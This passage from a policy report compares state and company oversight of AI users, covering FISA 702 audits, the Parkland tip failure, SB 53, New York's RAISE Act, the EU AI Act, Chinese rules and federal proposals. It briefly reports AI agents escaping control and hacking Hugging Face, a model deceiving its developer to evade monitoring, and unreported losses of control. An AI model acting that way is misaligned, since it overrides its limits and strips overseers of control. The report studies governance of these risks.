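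Those totals leave out searches made with a filter that let FBI staff pick people from a menu and read their communications with foreign targets. Justice Department overseers learned in August 2024 of the filter, which the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, describes as a way to search the data "under the radar". Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that the department found the filter ran new searches instead of just sorting old results, and that the FBI switched it off. The Board's staff think the harm to privacy was probably minimal, because the results would mostly have overlapped with those of an earlier search. Goitein (2026) pointed out in testimony to Congress that nobody had tracked these searches, so the number of violations is unknown.

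In March 2026 the surveillance court ordered agencies to re-engineer their filter tools. The American Prospect (2026) reported that the public knows this only because The New York Times obtained the government's talking points. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish the order within 15 days, but the order was still secret in early December. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank, had requested records of violations before the law expired on 12 June. The FBI planned to release the first 128 pages of those records in August.

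This history supports part of the claim that state monitoring is more accountable than company monitoring. Auditors outside the FBI can inspect its searches, and they report violations to a court and to Congress. No AI company has to let outsiders check how often its staff read conversations without good reason. Judged by the seven democratic criteria for policing, the state now does fairly well on information but poorly on redress, because people rarely learn that an agency has searched their messages.

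But official oversight can also fail for years. From 2006, judges approved the phone records programme about every 90 days. They heard only from the government and published no explanation until after Snowden had exposed the programme. The Board had no members from early 2008 until August 2012. A secret system for monitoring AI use could likewise have a court, an auditor and a set of rules without anyone telling the public that it existed.

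Strict oversight can also make investigators too cautious. Officials told the Board's staff that some FBI employees avoid searching for Americans because of the paperwork, tiredness with audits and fear for their careers. The staff worry that the FBI could miss threats as a result. Banks have the opposite incentive, to report too much. An agency that handled referrals from AI companies would need rules that punished careless searches without deterring justified ones.

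### A lapsed law that still operates

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the court had approved another year of surveillance in March and that existing orders remain valid until they run out. The last day is 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent, and it could hardly obtain 350,000 such orders a year.

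Supporters in both parties want to restore the law before the new Congress takes office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching it to the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups want Congress to require warrants for searches for Americans before it restores the law. Even that requirement would not protect foreigners, who make up most of the world's AI users. Congress had not decided by 18 November.

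Trust in the programme also depends on who runs it. Democrats' support for it collapsed in the spring after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to temporarily lead the intelligence community's central office. States may change their monitoring rules after an election, just as companies do when their managers change their minds.

### The warning before the Parkland shooting

On 14 February 2018, Nikolas Cruz killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. On 5 January, someone close to him had called the FBI's tip line about his guns, desire to kill people, erratic behaviour and disturbing posts, and warned that he might attack a school, according to the FBI statement in ABC13's *FBI failed to investigate tip on school shooter*.

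The FBI's initial review found that staff had not followed its procedures, which required them to treat the call as a potential threat to life and send it to the Miami office for investigation. Miami never received it. The FBI had also looked into an earlier online comment in which someone using the name "Nikolas Cruz" said they intended to become "a professional school shooter", but it did not identify the writer. Attorney General Jeff Sessions ordered a wider review of the Justice Department's processes, as WHYY's *FBI received tip on Florida suspect but did not investigate* (2018) reported.

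Few referrals from an AI company would be as good as that call. The caller knew Cruz personally, named him and predicted the kind of attack. OpenAI's reviewers had only text from a stranger when they decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge user. A company may therefore meet its responsibility by making a referral without making anyone safer.

The FBI's tip line received an average of 2,101 calls a day in 2017, according to MPR News' *FBI says it failed to investigate tip on Florida suspect* (2018), or about 767,000 over the year. If one in 1,000 described a real plot, staff would have had to pick out about two a day. This is another reason to send referrals about biological weapons to a separate specialist agency. The public learned of the mistake within two days because the attack took place and the FBI admitted its error. If Cruz had changed his mind, the mistake would probably have stayed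 unknown, much like a plot that an AI company fails to notice.

### The powers of states and companies

The Zazi and Parkland cases show what a state can do with a warning and how it can waste one. Its strengths and weaknesses are close to the reverse of a company's:

| Task | State | AI or cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| See a dangerous request | Only if a company or informant passes it on, or an agency is already watching the user | A model provider can scan it immediately |
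| Identify the user | Can demand records from many firms | Has what the user supplied, which may be false |
| Learn about the user's other activities | Can combine bank reports, travel records and classified intelligence | Sees its own service and whatever other firms share |
| Stop the user | Can follow, search and arrest, within legal limits | Can refuse to answer or close the account |
| Change the detection method | May need new rules, court approval or legislation | Can retrain a classifier in weeks |

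States can act quickly on a threat but are slower to repair their own systems. The FBI put Zazi under surveillance almost at once because the emails were alarming and the NSA knew whom he was writing to. The Justice Department discovered the problem with the FBI's filter in August 2024, and the court was still ordering changes to such tools 19 months later. Anthropic, by contrast, put a new classifier on Claude Fable 5 less than three weeks after the US government cut off foreign users.

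The NSA has plenty of skilled engineers, but it doesn't run the commercial models that a plotter would use, and it would need the provider's help to tell an unusual conversation from a normal one. The provider lacks the intelligence that might make an ordinary question alarming. A question about fermenters seems harmless when it comes from a brewery, but is much more worrying from someone an agency has linked to a terrorist group. The agency may be unable to share that link with a company whose staff have no security clearance, so the company could answer the question without knowing about the link.

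## What AI laws now let states see and do

The first laws written for the most capable AI models oblige developers to tell governments some of what they know. Most of this information concerns the models themselves and accidents involving them. Among the four main regimes, only China's makes companies report individual users:

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act | China: rules on generative AI |
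|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | August 2023 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same as California | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public |
| What | Critical safety incidents | Same as California | Serious incidents | Illegal content, and users who break the law |
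| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office | The "relevant" authorities |
| How fast | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | No fixed number of days |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by other laws; can include suspension of the service |
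| Concerns | Models and incidents | Models and incidents | Models and incidents | Content and users |
| Who decides whether to monitor users | The company | The company | The company, but the Commission can judge the result | The state |

If a provider discovers that a customer plans to release a virus and bans him before he has made it, the two American laws and the AI Act would not require a report, because the plan has not yet harmed anyone. A Chinese provider would have to restrict the user, keep the records and tell the authorities.

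### California's definition of catastrophe

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. He had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts to propose a new policy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 puts its main duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law's text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

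- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition clearly covers a terrorist who gets expert help with nerve gas from a model. It may not cover someone who uses a model to shut down a power grid, because a cyberattack counts only if no human meaningfully supervises it. Hackers who directed the model at every step would probably fall outside the definition, no matter how many people died.

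Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law lists ten topics the framework must cover, including cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators, but monitoring customers is not one of them. A company that promises in its framework to scan conversations can be fined if it breaks that promise. It can also drop the promise, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The risk of a fine makes voluntary commitments somewhat firmer, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

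The duty to report incidents is narrow. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve harm that has already happened, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the law's fines apply only to large ones.

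SB 53 also protects some employees who warn the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific danger from a catastrophic risk. This might help a safety reviewer whose managers ignored a customer's plan for a biological weapon. It would not have helped the OpenAI reviewers who reportedly wanted to warn police about the Tumbler Ridge user, because the danger from one potential gunman falls well short of the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

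The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was an early test of SB 53. State officials said it did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the first one. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

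California sued OpenAI in November under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. If this is true, an ordinary investigation revealed far more than the company had volunteered.

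Outsiders have had to look for breaches of the publication rules. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). After a similar complaint in February about a coding model, OpenAI told Fortune (2026) it was "confident in our compliance". Only the attorney general can sue for the fines. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so the public will get only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

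### New York's new office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and the same size thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The most important difference is the regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. Large developers must register with the office, disclose their main owners and pay its running costs. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the office write rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The office could perhaps use this power, without a new law, to ask companies how many users they flag, ban and report over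 weapons. A dedicated budget would also help it hire enough staff to do its work, which half of the American agencies regulating private guards lacked in 1971.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act came closer to covering users. The incidents developers had to report included "unauthorized use of a frontier model," according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. That category might have included some customers who broke a company's rules, but the final text omits it. The amendment also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

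Illinois has enacted the same type of law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this approach because AI changes faster than lawmakers can write detailed rules. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that under SB 53, companies design their own risk management, since they have most of the expertise, and government checks their claims. Singer and colleagues add that California still needs to strengthen independent testing and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Without these, the state has to trust the companies and can verify very little.

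### The EU's AI Act

The EU's threshold for the most capable models is a tenth of the American one. Providers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks and protect the models from theft.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how a company can comply with the EU AI Act. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show in some other way that it meets the law. The code covers risks from weapons of mass destruction and hacking. It lists monitoring and filtering what users type and what the model answers as one example of a safeguard, but a company could rely on other measures, such as restricting access to a model, if it can justify them.

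Reporting deadlines under the code depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious damage to health or property. Each period starts when the company learns that its model may have been involved. In a biological attack, the first victims might fall ill weeks after the attacker's last conversation with the model, so these reports would help investigate the attack but not prevent it.

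The AI Act gives officials much stronger inspection powers than the American state laws do. The Commission can demand documents, test a model through its programming interface or examine its source code, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. These powers took effect in August 2026 under the Act's timetable. An inspector could use them to send a model test requests for help with a pathogen and count how many its safeguards fail to block. The Act also allows larger fines. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California.

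The European Commission can more easily tell a company that its safeguards are too weak than order it to scan every conversation. A scanning order would be difficult because the Digital Services Act bans general monitoring, and that ban may cover chatbots.

### Compulsory monitoring in China

China has gone furthest in making AI companies monitor their users for the state. Its 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", which cover AI-generated text, images and sound, require providers to review what users enter and what the system produces, by machine or by hand. Providers must also verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number, before letting them publish. The Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, also require providers to act against users who break the law and to report them. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security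 assessment and register their algorithms, and officials can require them to explain their training data and methods.

These rules close several gaps in the American system. They make it hard for a banned user to return under a false name, and they require companies to report dangerous users to the state. They also forbid content that endangers national unity or incites people to overthrow the socialist system, so providers must screen for political dissent with the same filters and reviewers they use to screen for bomb-making.

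China's published results mostly concern content. By the end of March 2025, the national internet regulator had registered 346 generative AI services. In a campaign that spring, it acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed about 960,000 items and penalised about 3,700 accounts. Those totals do not show how many users AI companies reported to the police, or whether any of them was planning an attack. They are good evidence that a state can impose monitoring on a large industry, but they do not show how well this prevents catastrophic misuse. Chinese companies also release open-weight models, and the rules do not apply to someone who runs one at home in another country.

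### Proposals in Congress

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. Some general laws apply in particular cases. For instance, publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but a conversation about a pathogen would rarely qualify.

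Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. The bill would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Moran wants the government to have the information to act quickly when a system goes wrong. The department would consult developers when setting the reporting thresholds, to avoid unnecessary burdens. That is sensible if officials lack technical knowledge, but California's experience suggests that a threshold can easily end up too high. The bill covers what models do, so a company could still choose not to report a dangerous user.

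A bipartisan draft bill in the Senate would go further. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, says he is concerned about biological and nuclear threats. Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, insists that developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models.

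The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the tests and how much power the government should have. The draft would also override state AI laws. One national rule would be simpler for companies, but a weak federal law could end the reporting that California and New York now require.

A duty of care might lead companies to monitor users even if the law doesn't explicitly require it. A provider would struggle to show that it had been careful if it released a model capable of helping with biological weapons and never looked at how people used it. American courts would then have to decide whether this legal pressure turns the provider's monitoring into a government search.

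Several senators have proposed civil and criminal penalties for both makers and users of advanced models when the models are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argue that the penalties would give companies more reason to prevent attacks. This would address the main weakness of private monitoring, which is that most of the damage falls on people outside the company. But very large penalties can also push companies into reporting users indiscriminately.

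### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has shown lawmakers its own draft bill, which Politico described in October. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Independent evaluators registered with the department would assess developers periodically and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

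The case for this design is that a high threshold and a judge protect companies from vague or arbitrary orders, like the one that made Anthropic cut off all foreign users in June. Under the draft, no other federal department could use the framework to suspend a model.

Critics call the proposal autocratic and say it would let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. This criticism is harsh, since California's law already uses the same numbers. A stronger objection is to the word "imminent", which also weakened OpenAI's rule for calling the police. A model that would help novices grow a pathogen might not pose an imminent risk on the day of its release, because nobody would yet have tried to use it for that.

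The 72-hour period also starts only when an assessment ends, so a slow evaluator could take months to give a warning. The companies would pay the evaluators, although the fee could not depend on the result.

### What government testers may inspect

The US and British governments already have technical staff who test AI models. The American staff work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British staff at the AI Security Institute. Both look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill in hacking or biology, and try to get past the models' safeguards.

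In 2025 Anthropic gave both bodies access to versions of its Constitutional Classifiers and fixed weaknesses they found. OpenAI let the British institute attack its safeguards against biological misuse. These exercises are the closest thing yet to an audit with planted requests, which is needed when threats are rare. Unlike most outside researchers, the testers can consult government weapons experts about what would really help an attacker.

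Their access depends on agreements with the companies. Neither body has a legal right to enter a company, see a model before its release or publish what it finds over the company's objection. Klobuchar is still asking Congress to make cooperation compulsory, a sign that the American testers can insist on very little. A developer with poor safeguards can decline to take part, which is a serious defect in a safety inspection.

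The agreements also cover models and filters, not customers. Testers can find out whether a classifier would block a given question about a virus, but they do not routinely see who asked such questions, which accounts the company banned or which users it decided not to report. An inspector would need this information to check a decision like OpenAI's in the Tumbler Ridge case. Such access would be far more intrusive than testing, so it would need rules on which records inspectors may open and whether names stay hidden.

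### Private overseers with a public licence

Some reformers want the state to license private inspectors rather than do the inspecting itself. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies, each with its own technical standards. A developer could choose one, submit to its scrutiny and receive a certificate that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort suits over customers' misuse of its models.

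Ball thinks different approaches should compete, because a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and nobody yet knows which rules work. He wants to regulate companies rather than individual models, because companies now update models almost weekly and a threshold based on training soon goes out of date. He wants the system to encourage, among other things, monitoring use to detect illicit requests. A private overseer could also pass information between rival developers, who might break antitrust law if they exchanged it directly.

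Overseers could compete to be lenient, because a developer will prefer an inspector who is cheap and asks few questions, and an inspector who fails a client may lose the fee. Ball acknowledges this possible "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests which safeguards matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to a random selection of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories polluted less. Anthropic's draft forbids fees that depend on the result, which is only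 a small part of this system. A regulator that assigned evaluators to AI companies and sometimes repeated their tests would come much closer to it.

The legal protection in Ball's proposal is a harder problem. Providers already bear too little of the damage from an attack to have enough reason to prevent it, and the protection would also stop victims' families from suing them. Prevention would then depend almost entirely on the quality of the overseer. It might be better to protect certified companies only up to a certain amount, or only if they pass surprise tests. Ball made the proposal before he joined OpenAI, which would benefit from such protection.

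### The precedent of gene synthesis

In 2009, several companies that make DNA to order founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. Members screened voluntarily and bore the cost themselves, while competitors outside the group could avoid it.

Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) tested this screening by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Nobody would have learned this from the suppliers' own records, because an order that passes the screen looks like any other.

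Governments have since moved slowly towards making DNA screening compulsory. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the EU. DNA screening is easier than AI monitoring because each order is for a known physical product. It also provides a second chance to stop an attacker whose conversations an AI company never saw.

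### Whom the public trusts

Surveys suggest that Americans have little confidence in either the government or companies to handle AI well. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 62% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The two questions were about different tasks, so the three-point gap does not show that people trust companies more.

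Trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% did, compared with 44% in the United States. When Pew asked about other powers, a median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Since the leading American companies serve users all over the world, many of the people watched by a monitoring system run from Washington would distrust it from the start.

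Neither survey asked who should read chatbot conversations or decide when to call the police. Someone may want the government to set safety rules for AI and still object to an official reading their questions about an illness. To measure views on monitoring, a survey would have to pose a concrete choice, such as whether an AI company, a court or a government agency should decide what happens to a user whose questions about a virus have alarmed a reviewer.
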